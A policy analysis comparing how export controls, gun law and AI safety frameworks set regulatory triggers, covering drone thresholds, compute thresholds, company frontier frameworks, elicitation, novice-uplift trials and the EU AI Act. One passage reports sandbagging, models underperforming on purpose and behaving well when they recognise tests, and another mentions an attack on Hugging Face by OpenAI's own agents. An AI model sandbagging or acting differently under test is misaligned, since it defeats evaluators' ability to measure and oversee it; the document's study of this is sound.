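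Thresholds for small civilian drones have become outdated even faster. American export rules used to place national security controls on a drone that could fly out of its operator's sight for an hour, or for 30 minutes if it could also cope with strong gusts. By 2026 ordinary commercial drones could do this. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, relaxed the controls on drones with less than an hour's endurance. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Drone Export Controls to Bolster Defense Industrial Base* quotes the bureau acknowledging that the rules "have not kept pace" with the commercial market. Seven months later, *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) dropped the gust test and raised the limit to three hours.

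So the lower endurance threshold changed sixfold in a year. Endurance was anyway a poor measure of the danger small drones had come to pose, because a racing drone carrying an explosive needs only minutes in the air.

### What the designer intended

Another approach is to look at why an item has the features it has. How much a control covers then depends on its wording, and the MTCR defines three phrases of increasing breadth. An item is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other use. It is "designed or modified" for a missile if someone gave it properties that suit it to one, even if it also works elsewhere, like a titanium-coated pump that can move corrosive liquids other than rocket propellant. It is "usable in" a missile if it would work in one, even if nobody designed it for that purpose, as with any memory chip built to military specifications. The drafters' choice of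 phrase can determine whether a control list covers a handful of products or most of an industry.

American law defines "specially designed" more broadly than the MTCR does, using a two-stage test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition provisionally covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function that a control list describes. It also covers parts, accessories, attachments and software for use with a listed item.

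The second stage releases some of these add-ons. Screws, washers and springs are released whatever product they are used in. So is a part that does the same job as one already in production for an unlisted product, if it has the same performance and an equivalent shape and fit. A part is also released if the company has documents from the time of development, such as marketing plans or contracts, showing that it developed the part as a general-purpose item or for both listed and ordinary products. These releases apply only to parts, accessories, attachments and software, so a complete drone can't qualify.

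BIS illustrates the first stage with a garage door opener. The control list includes devices specially designed to set off explosives electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so somebody could wire it to a bomb. But because it was designed only to open a door, its range is short and its coding is simple. It lacks the properties that distinguish a purpose-built detonator, so it stays off the list. A transmitter with a longer range, better protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be on it.

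A drone's classification depends on whether its maker designed or modified it for military use. BIS said in August 2026 that a drone needs review as a possible military aircraft if, for a military customer, its maker has added even one minor feature that a civilian version would not have. For example, if a company fits a survey drone with lights visible only through night-vision goggles because an army asked for them, it has to consider whether it is selling a military aircraft, even though the lights do not increase the drone's payload or range.

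The intent test has the opposite weakness when the maker is innocent. Because it depends on what the designer intended, it can do little about a use that the buyer thinks of later. Designers of racing drones and camera drones wanted to sell them to hobbyists, and their files would show nothing else. The exemption for garage door openers is sensible, but it also covers something that a bomb-maker can buy in a shop.

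### The open slot for encryption

A product can also be ready for an add-on without containing it. American officials faced this problem with encryption, whose export they controlled because it could keep intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. A software company could try to avoid the controls by shipping what exporters called "crypto-with-a-hole", a program with no encryption but with an interface where the customer could add it.

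The legal term for a mechanism that lets a customer or another party insert encryption without the manufacturer's help was *open cryptographic interface*. *Encryption Policy* (2000), a set of questions and answers from the US Commerce Department, explained how a company could avoid including one. For example, the company could bind the program permanently to particular encryption code, or have the program accept only modules that carried the company's digital signature. Requiring a signature was acceptable because the company then decided which modules could be added.

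In October 2000 the US Commerce Department eased its encryption rules but kept tighter controls on products with open interfaces for adding encryption than on most finished encryption products. The final rule (Federal Register, 2000) let companies export products with these interfaces to the European Union and eight other countries after filing a classification request. Exports elsewhere needed a licence, unless the customer was a subsidiary of an American company using the product internally. Companies could sell products with strong, fixed encryption to private buyers in most of the world after a government review.

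A program with an open interface for adding encryption needed an export licence, while a finished product with encryption built in did not, because reviewers could examine the finished product and know what they were approving. Approving an open interface would have meant approving any encryption that anyone might later write for it. The rule covered a program because it could accept the add-on, regardless of what the program could do on the day of export or whether there was evidence that the buyer meant to alter it. This makes it the closest precedent for regulating a product by the add-ons it will accept.

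Officials dealt separately with encryption that was built into a product but switched off. They called it dormant and controlled both the product and whatever the manufacturer used to activate it. This covers a case the open-interface rule would miss, where the seller ships the dangerous part first and supplies the means to activate it later.

Nearly all useful software can connect to other programs, so the definition leaves out general programming interfaces, which pass along encrypted and unencrypted data alike and do no encrypting themselves. Without that exemption, the rule could have covered any program able to pass a file to another. But the exemption also let a user encrypt a message in one program and send it with another. Encryption code was also becoming freely available to the public, and the same 2000 rule relaxed the treatment of published code. Restricting one company's interface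 matters much less when users have other ways to combine the same two pieces of software. The definition was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations in August 2026.

American drone rules apply the same idea to hardware. They control certain drones that have a spraying system holding more than 20 litres, and also drones designed or modified to take one. These systems mostly spray crops, but they could spread a chemical or biological agent. A physical fitting is easier to define than an opening in software, because an inspector can see the mounts and measure the tank. The Predator XP drone is the reverse case, because it has no places to attach weapons.

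### Sensitive parts in cheap drones

When BIS loosened its drone export rules in August 2026, it kept strict controls on cheap drones that contain certain parts. A drone that flies for less than three hours, has a range of less than 300 km and contains no sensitive parts can now go to most countries without a licence. The same drone remains under national security controls if it carries a thermal camera, laser or navigation sensor above a listed level of performance. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the exporter then needs a licence for every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

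The exception exists because a foreign army might buy a drone only to remove its camera. BIS worried that adversaries could get controlled equipment by buying inexpensive drones with "high-performance, easily-removable payloads", as the law firm Steptoe quotes the agency. Without the exception, a company that needed a licence to export the camera could have avoided the requirement by attaching the camera to a $1,000 drone.

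The MTCR has a similar rule for the largest systems. If a system includes a Category I part, such as a complete rocket stage, the whole system becomes Category I, unless nobody could separate, remove or copy the part. Both rules depend on how easily a buyer can take the product apart. A maker has a case for lighter treatment under the MTCR rule if it seals the component so that removal would destroy it.

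An official can apply a parts rule by checking a list of components, without guessing anyone's plans. But the rule works only when the listed parts are scarce. A soldier who wants to drop a grenade on a trench needs only a drone with an ordinary camera, and today's ordinary cameras would have counted as sensitive not long ago. A buyer can also get around the rule by ordering a plain drone from one country and a better sensor from another.

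Ordinary parts have been enough for much larger weapons. Investigators who took apart Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones and Iranian Shahed-136 attack drones recovered in Ukraine found commercial microchips from American and European companies. Many of these chips are also used in cars, appliances and industrial machines. Governments had restricted sales of electronics to both countries, and after the 2022 invasion they extended the restrictions on Russia to many everyday components, but distributors and resellers in other countries still stocked the parts.

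These discoveries show that parts got through, but not that the controls had no effect. Some of the chips may have left the factory before the rules changed. Smugglers who get around a control charge for it, and a manufacturer that has to redesign a circuit board around whatever parts it can find will build fewer drones. Investigators can't tell from a dismantled drone how many others its makers failed to finish.

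### The buyer and the purpose

Because a list cannot include every useful part, governments also control exports according to the buyer or the purpose. MTCR members agree to require a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that the item may be for use in delivering weapons of mass destruction. If the exporter knows of such a purpose, the exporter must tell the authorities, who then decide whether the item needs a licence.

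Under the American definition of knowledge, officials can infer that an exporter knew something if it consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. Sellers must therefore take warning signs seriously, such as a delivery address that doesn't match the payment account.

When the US government knows something that a seller does not, it can send that company an *"is informed" letter*, requiring it to get a licence to export a particular item or to supply a particular customer or country. The government doesn't have to amend the public list or wait for industry comments first. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it had received such a letter covering exports of its most advanced data-centre chips to China. The public rules followed that October.

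A letter is fast and can be very precise, and it lets officials act on intelligence they would not want to publish. But it binds only the company that receives it. A competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter, and other companies may not learn that the government has seen a danger. A letter also works only if there is an exporter to write to. Officials can send one to a chip company with a handful of large customers, but they can't usefully write to everyone who might resell a hobby drone.

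For large weapon systems, governments can also ask the buyer for promises. Before an MTCR member approves the export of a listed item that could contribute to such a weapon, it must obtain an assurance that the receiving government will use the item only for the stated purpose and will not copy or modify it without consent, which directly rules out unapproved add-ons. The United States also checks on some of its exports after delivery. Such promises have some value when the buyer is a government that wants spare parts and future sales, but they do little to restrain an unknown private buyer.

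China's rules for civilian drones have shifted from lists of items towards this kind of control. *Understanding China's Export Controls*, by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues, describes how the war in Ukraine pushed Beijing to restrict some drone technology under its 2020 export control law.

On September 1, 2023, China's Ministry of Commerce began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and, for up to two years, for some consumer drones with more advanced features. It also banned exporting any other civilian drone for military purposes. A year later, the ministry ended the temporary licences for consumer drones and adjusted the list of parts. It kept a general ban on exporting unlisted civilian drones for military use, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Controls on ordinary camera drones therefore came to depend on the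 drone's intended use rather than its specifications.

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security similarly freed drones with less than three hours' endurance from most licence requirements but brought them under its rules on military buyers and uses. The new rule is stricter for some of these drones, which had not been capable enough to appear on the earlier list. According to Wilson Sonsini, companies must now make sure that sales involving Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela are not for a military buyer or use.

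By then, both governments were dealing with dangerous and harmless drones that were the same product. Of these legal tools, only a purpose test can distinguish the two, but it depends on information that the seller of a cheap product rarely has. A shopkeeper in a third country may not know who will fly the drone, and the manufacturer knows even less. Neither DJI's suspension of sales nor China's later ban kept the company's drones from the front in Ukraine.

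### How easily somebody can convert it

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm to include any weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The statute makes no exception for a gun that the buyer still has to finish. A company that sells firearms must have a federal licence, keep records, check buyers' backgrounds, and sell guns with serial numbers.

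Companies began selling kits for making pistols at home, and many did not consider a kit to be a firearm. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Some of that growth may reflect more diligent reporting. The government told the courts that almost all of its attempts to trace the owners had failed.

In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that applied the Gun Control Act to gun kits that a buyer could readily complete. In judging what counts as "readily", ATF would consider the time, expertise and equipment required, the ease of the work, and the availability of the missing parts. Nearly the same factors determine how easy it is to add a dangerous capability to an AI system.

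Manufacturers and gun owners challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, used a kit called "Buy Build Shoot" as an example. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

The Court judged whether 21 minutes was quick enough by comparing the kit with a starter gun, which Congress had named in the Act as an example of a weapon it covers. Starter guns fire blanks at races. They have blocked barrels and aren't designed to fire bullets, so they can only count as firearms because somebody can readily convert them. A person with no special knowledge can do this in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware shop. The kit took no more time, skill or equipment than that, so the Act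 covered it too.

The Act requires that an item be a weapon as well as easy to convert. The challengers argued that a box of parts is not a weapon, and pointed out that Congress had written "combination of parts" into other definitions but not into this one. Gorsuch answered that people often name an unfinished object by its purpose, as when someone who buys a table from IKEA calls it a table before spending hours assembling it. The name of the "Buy Build Shoot" kit made its purpose plain. An industrial tool that fires a projectile with an explosive charge is not a weapon, even if it easily works as one.

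A camera drone would therefore fall outside a law with this wording, even if arming it took five minutes. The test works for gun kits because they have almost no use except being made into guns. To cover a product with many legitimate uses, a legislature would have to drop the requirement that the product already be a weapon. A test based on ease of conversion alone would then also cover kitchen chemicals and delivery vans.

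The Supreme Court also declined to set a limit on what counts as "readily" convertible. Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. ATF had excluded raw castings and unmachined blocks of metal, and the kit in the case was clearly covered, but many products lie in between. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court could uphold it by finding it valid for some kits. It did not decide whether the rule covers a kit that takes three hours and a drill press to finish. The seller of such a kit can also leave out a part, or sell the kit in two boxes, and argue that it now takes too much work to qualify.

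Because "readily" is vague, it can cover new technology without an amendment, which a fixed number cannot always do. In 1968 a private person could not practically make a reliable gun at home, because the milling equipment and materials cost too much. Three-dimensional printing and stronger plastics changed that, and Congress did not have to amend the law, whereas officials have had to keep rewriting the endurance limit for drones. The burden falls on the seller, whose product can legally become a firearm because another company has started selling a better tool. But the seller can at least check by timing how long somebody who has never seen the kit takes to finish it.

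## Triggers based on what a model can do

No test of how dangerous an AI model could become is as simple as timing a novice assembling a gun kit. The first AI rules therefore used the amount of computation used in training, which developers already measure, as a stand-in for capability.

### Counting training computation

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for severe risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong for its model. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, along with the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences,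 such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much computation a model will take, and an official can check the figure against the chips the developer rented or owned. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) describes training computation as the common first measure for identifying models that deserve closer examination. As a first filter, it only has to spare most developers from testing without missing the dangerous models.

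Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, argues that it will miss them. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from the observation that developers were getting less from bigger training runs and more from letting a model compute for longer on each task. On the estimates Ord cites, ten times more computation during use often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times more computation in training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb:

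effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra use

with each quantity in powers of ten. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU figure, and let it use 10,000 times the normal computation on a task. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both lines. Reaching the EU line would take only 27 times the normal computation, and reaching the old American line about 700 times.

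The 2023 estimates of compute-equivalent gain allow a rough check of Ord's factor of 0.7. Step-by-step prompting multiplied the running cost by 10 and had a gain of over 9, which implies a factor of at least 0.95. The LATS agent multiplied the cost by 80 and had a gain of over 10, which implies at least 0.53, and choosing among 100 answers implies at least 0.61. All three are consistent with Ord's range of 0.5 to 1. But they come from mathematics, programming and similar tests where extra computation works well, and none of the methods multiplied the cost by more than 200, while Ord's example multiplies it by 10,000.

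Ord accepts that this is the main weakness of the argument. Many methods reach a plateau where more computation does nothing, and getting past it can take skilled researchers a long time. An old model given 100,000 times its usual computation might gain nothing from most of it. The GPT-4 agents of 2024 reached a plateau within half a million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra made good use of 73 million. Ord's objection has therefore become stronger for recent models, though not for every old model below the line.

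The extra computation still costs money for every answer. At 10,000 times the computation, a one-cent answer costs $100, and a million such answers cost $100 million. So a threshold on training computation works better against harms that need volume, such as mass fraud, than against a single attack on a valuable target.

Regulators can't easily fix the threshold by also counting the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Ord's round figures are 10¹³ tokens to train a large model and 1,000 tokens for an answer. An answer 10,000 times as long would add only a millionth to the total, even if it gave a very different result. Ord also points out that such a threshold would depend on how someone uses the model, and would no longer separate dangerous models from safe ones. Ord considers a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.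 By late 2026 most leading models fit that description, so the lower threshold would in practice become the only one.

A developer can also make the gains from extra computation permanent by training the model on the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by searching through possible moves, training its network to predict what the search would choose, and then searching again with the better network. The finished network played at about the level of a human professional without search, but the same network with search had a rating of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Ord thinks language models might improve through a similar cycle, though it is unclear how far this would go.

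OpenAI now follows both approaches. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it relies on legal compute thresholds, while the company's older Preparedness Framework does not and sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks.

### From a threat to a threshold

Company frameworks start with a *threat model*, an account of who could cause what harm and how a model would help them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if it meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible route to harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible with tools available around 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Biology and chemistry, hacking, and the automation of AI research met these conditions,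 while persuasion did not and is covered by OpenAI's usage rules.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does have a threshold for manipulation, though Google calls it exploratory. An unusually persuasive model could therefore trigger a safeguard at one company but not at the other, even if both agreed on its test results.

A threshold describes the least a model would have to be able to do for the threat to become real. The companies' thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons show how much depends on the wording:

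| Company | Whom the model would help, and to do what | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | People with a basic technical background, to create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Google ("uplift level 1") | Groups with low to medium resources, to cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ("non-novel" weapons) | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None stated; the help must be "significant" |

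Some thresholds already include add-ons. A model reaches OpenAI's higher "Critical" level in biology if connecting it to tools and equipment would let it make a dangerous biological agent without human help. The Critical level in hacking includes "a tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

Anthropic goes further and titles its list "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. An operator could push a model over that threshold by giving it more access, without changing its weights. So some triggers in capability frameworks depend on how a model is deployed.

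### What testers assume about add-ons

Once a company has set a threshold, its testers must decide how hard to try to get the model to reach it. OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the system. Its testers are supposed to use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights, as it did with gpt-oss.

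Google's testers "seek to apply appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. This standard is looser than OpenAI's in two respects. The word "appropriate" lets testers choose the scaffold, and a system people are likely to build may be weaker than one a determined adversary could build. The difference matters little for a hosted model, whose provider can watch what customers do, but it matters more for an open-weight model, because somebody among its millions of users will probably try an unlikely combination of add-ons.

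Anthropic's current policy has no comparable instruction on scaffolding or fine-tuning. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic told testers to spend 1% of a model's computation on elicitation. In 2024 it replaced this with a general duty to match the efforts it expected of adversaries, because specific methods went out of date. Since rewriting the policy again in February 2026, Anthropic has published regular Risk Reports, in which it must set out the evidence about each model's capabilities and argue from it. Without specific instructions, testers can keep up with new methods, but outsiders can no longer check whether they took a particular step.

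The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets the most detailed duties. Signatories must use elicitation methods at least as good as the state of the art, such as extra computation, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. Their elicitation must match what realistic misusers could achieve. It must also match the scaffolding and tools of the products that will contain the model, including products they know others have built around similar models. This last duty comes closest to making a developer responsible for add-ons that others will supply.

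Not every company has promised this much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests AI models, found provisions on elicitation in seven company policies and on accountability in twelve.

### Safety margins and retesting

OpenAI treats any single test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since better scaffolds will appear after the test. A company that waits for a model to reach the threshold will therefore act too late. The usual solution is to add a safety margin and act when a model comes within some distance of the threshold. The margin has to cover whatever the testers missed and any improvement before the next test.

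Anthropic's first policy set a buffer of six times the *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. The evidence on scaffolding suggests that this buffer was small. All four methods in the 2023 table of compute-equivalent gains exceeded a ninefold gain on some tests, so any one of them could have exceeded the buffer if the testers had left it out. If they had included it, the buffer would have had to cover only methods invented later.

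In 2024 Anthropic dropped the number, explaining that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Google instead sets *alert thresholds* below each of its critical levels, meant to give warning if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the gap is too small, Google may test more often or move the threshold.

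A developer can also leave a margin by acting when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than waiting for confirmation. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Twenty-five days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold "with the right tools and access".

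OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps the company took in the meantime: a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, stronger isolation of its research computers, and a hold on its largest planned training run. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents had also prompted these steps. The company began monitoring Astra whenever it was used with tools, and estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computation as the activity it covered. OpenAI introduced this safeguard because of the model's capability, but applied it only to runs with tools.

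Retesting is supposed to catch what changes after release. OpenAI's framework applies again when the company makes a significant change to how it offers a model, such as allowing fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features. Google repeats its tests on a new version if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for safety. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between.

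Most of these occasions depend on something the developer does. But an outsider can publish a much better scaffold for an existing model without the developer changing anything. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation methods and reassesses its tests as needed, and Google learns from monitoring after release, but neither has committed to retest within a fixed time. For an open-weight model, a new test could only warn people.

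### Who decides, and what follows

At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company's leaders decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's April 2026 revision, welcomes the new lower thresholds but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust that oversees the company asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information.

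The consequences have also become less certain. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be right, but a company has a commercial reason to accept an argument against pausing its own work. A law that bound every developer would remove the problem. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

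### Trials with novices

The thresholds for biological weapons refer to people, so the best evidence comes from experiments that compare people who have a model with people who do not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Everyone had internet access, and about half could also use language models. The tasks were harmless but together resembled the work of building a virus from genetic material.

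Four of the 77 people with a model completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the model group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

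This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about smaller effects, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers would have needed about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. A doubling could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried.

Studies of planning and computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. In a smaller trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, compared with 25% for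 those with only the internet. Anthropic released that model with stricter protections as a precaution.

The results are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. A novice also has to handle tiny volumes of liquid and keep cells alive, and a chatbot is less helpful with those tasks. A threshold based on written tests alone would probably take effect well before a model gave novices the full ability the threshold describes. OpenAI's precautionary "High" rating for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 may be an example.

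Trials also do not set an upper limit on how much a model can help. In the computer-based study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Trials are slow, too. The laboratory results appeared about six months after the last session, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those tested.

### Ways a capability test can mislead

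Testers who don't draw out a model's full capabilities will report that a dangerous model is safe. For example, the 15th-ranked model in Booz Allen's comparison matched the leader once it had a harness. Requiring testers to use the best available scaffolds and adding safety margins both reduce this error, but they can't eliminate it, because nobody knows how good next year's scaffolds will be. Low scores should therefore expire, but high scores don't have to, because a model that has broken into a network has already demonstrated the capability.

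A model might also do badly on purpose, which testers call *sandbagging*. This becomes easier as models get better at recognising tests. OpenAI responds by finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging, or else by assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do if it tried. Google has a threshold for models that can both work out their circumstances and evade basic oversight. Fine-tuning a model on the tested task may also help, since it rewards the model for doing its best. Sandbagging can only make a model look less capable than it is, because a model can hide its ability to write a working attack but can't produce one without that ability. Tests of a model's *willingness* to cause harm are less reliable, because a model that recognises the test can behave well while being tested.

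Counting every foreseeable add-on leads to the opposite error. The small research models in the experiments on filtered training data took 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. If a regulator applied Ord's rule and allowed for 100,000 times the usual computation during use, such a model would count as 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, seven times the EU line. Nobody thinks it is that capable, and its performance would plateau long before it used that much computation. If the only test is whether somebody could make a model dangerous, there is no obvious limit to which models the rule would cover.

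The frameworks deal with this by describing a particular adversary, as OpenAI did in its test of gpt-oss. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Specifying a budget and a level of skill lets testers check which modifications are "foreseeable" by attempting them. Officials still have to choose the budget, and a larger one will cover many more models.

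Measuring a model's ability also doesn't show how much it adds to what attackers already have, so OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021 and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. Raman and colleagues recommend judging increases in risk against suitable base cases. A fixed baseline also catches a series of small increases that comparisons with the latest models would miss.

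As the baseline ages, though, it becomes less useful for deciding how strictly to control a model. If people can already download an equally capable model, strict controls on a hosted one may inconvenience its customers and protect nobody. Both companies allow for this separately. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, but only if it says so publicly, judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remains more protective than the rival. Google considers other public models when it assesses the risk that remains. It seems right to separate whether a model is dangerous from whether withholding it would help, because a company can then admit the danger even if it decides that withholding the model would do little good.

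### The voluntary American review

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order on testing AI models before release. The order asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials had until August 1 to write the rules for this voluntary review. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The rules were still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

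Public information about the White House rules comes mainly from press reports. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cites people familiar with the rules, who said the rules cover closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability on benchmarks. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reported the exemption.

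The review is voluntary, but executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later. OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the rules. Ramkumar's sources expected the review to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. They also warned that companies and officials might disagree about which models count as state of the art. Because the definition is secret, anyone who has not read it will find it even harder to tell which models count. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the rules published, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

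There are practical arguments for the exemption. A review takes time, the delay is hardest on small developers, and the administration wanted American alternatives to cheap Chinese models, which the review doesn't cover either. American open-weight models have also tended to trail the best closed ones. But if the review is meant to find dangerous abilities before release, the exemption leaves out the models for which a late discovery is most harmful, because nobody can recall published weights.

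"State of the art" is also a relative standard that rises with every release. A closed model that only matches one reviewed in the spring may escape review in the autumn because better models have appeared, although it can do just as much damage. A fixed standard, such as whether a model can take over a particular simulated network without help, would still cover it. Officials would then have to review more models each year or openly decide that an ability no longer worried them.

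## Triggers based on how a model is modified and used

The European Union's AI Act regulates the most advanced models by the computation used to train them, but it also regulates AI systems by their purpose. The same chatbot can be almost unregulated when used to check job advertisements and strictly regulated when used to rank applicants. A company that gives a system a new purpose, or retrains a model heavily enough, can take on duties that would otherwise belong to the maker.

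### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on use start from a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, according to its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The *provider* is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

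A purpose is high-risk if the Act lists it under one of eight areas. The law firm Arthur Cox gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the data behind it, document it, make human oversight possible and show in a *conformity assessment* that it meets these requirements.

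Within those areas, similar tasks can be classified differently. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidance that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in a job advertisement is not high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications a person has chosen may be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. So is a tool that filters candidates by a score the employer mainly relies on.

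The best argument for deployment-based triggers is that all four tools could run on the same model. A test of the model alone would give the same result for all four, so a rule based on that test would have to restrict every tool or none. A rule based on use protects applicants from a bad ranking without restricting an employer who only wants a fairer advertisement.

The weakness is that the provider writes the documents that define the purpose. Under the draft guidance, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. Providers of general-purpose assistants therefore have a strong reason to exclude those uses in their terms, whether or not they do much to enforce the exclusion.

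### When a customer becomes the provider

Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that system.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives an example of a changed purpose. A company licenses a general-purpose assistant and uses it to build a recruiting tool that turns a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. Nobody has altered the model, but the company is now the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

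Schnurr finds the law unclear if the company gives the assistant to all its staff and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' experience while still ranking them by hand. He warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* quotes a lawyer who sees a potential "massive time bomb", because a company could become a provider without realising it. The article gives the example of an employee who screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot even though Microsoft's terms forbid it.

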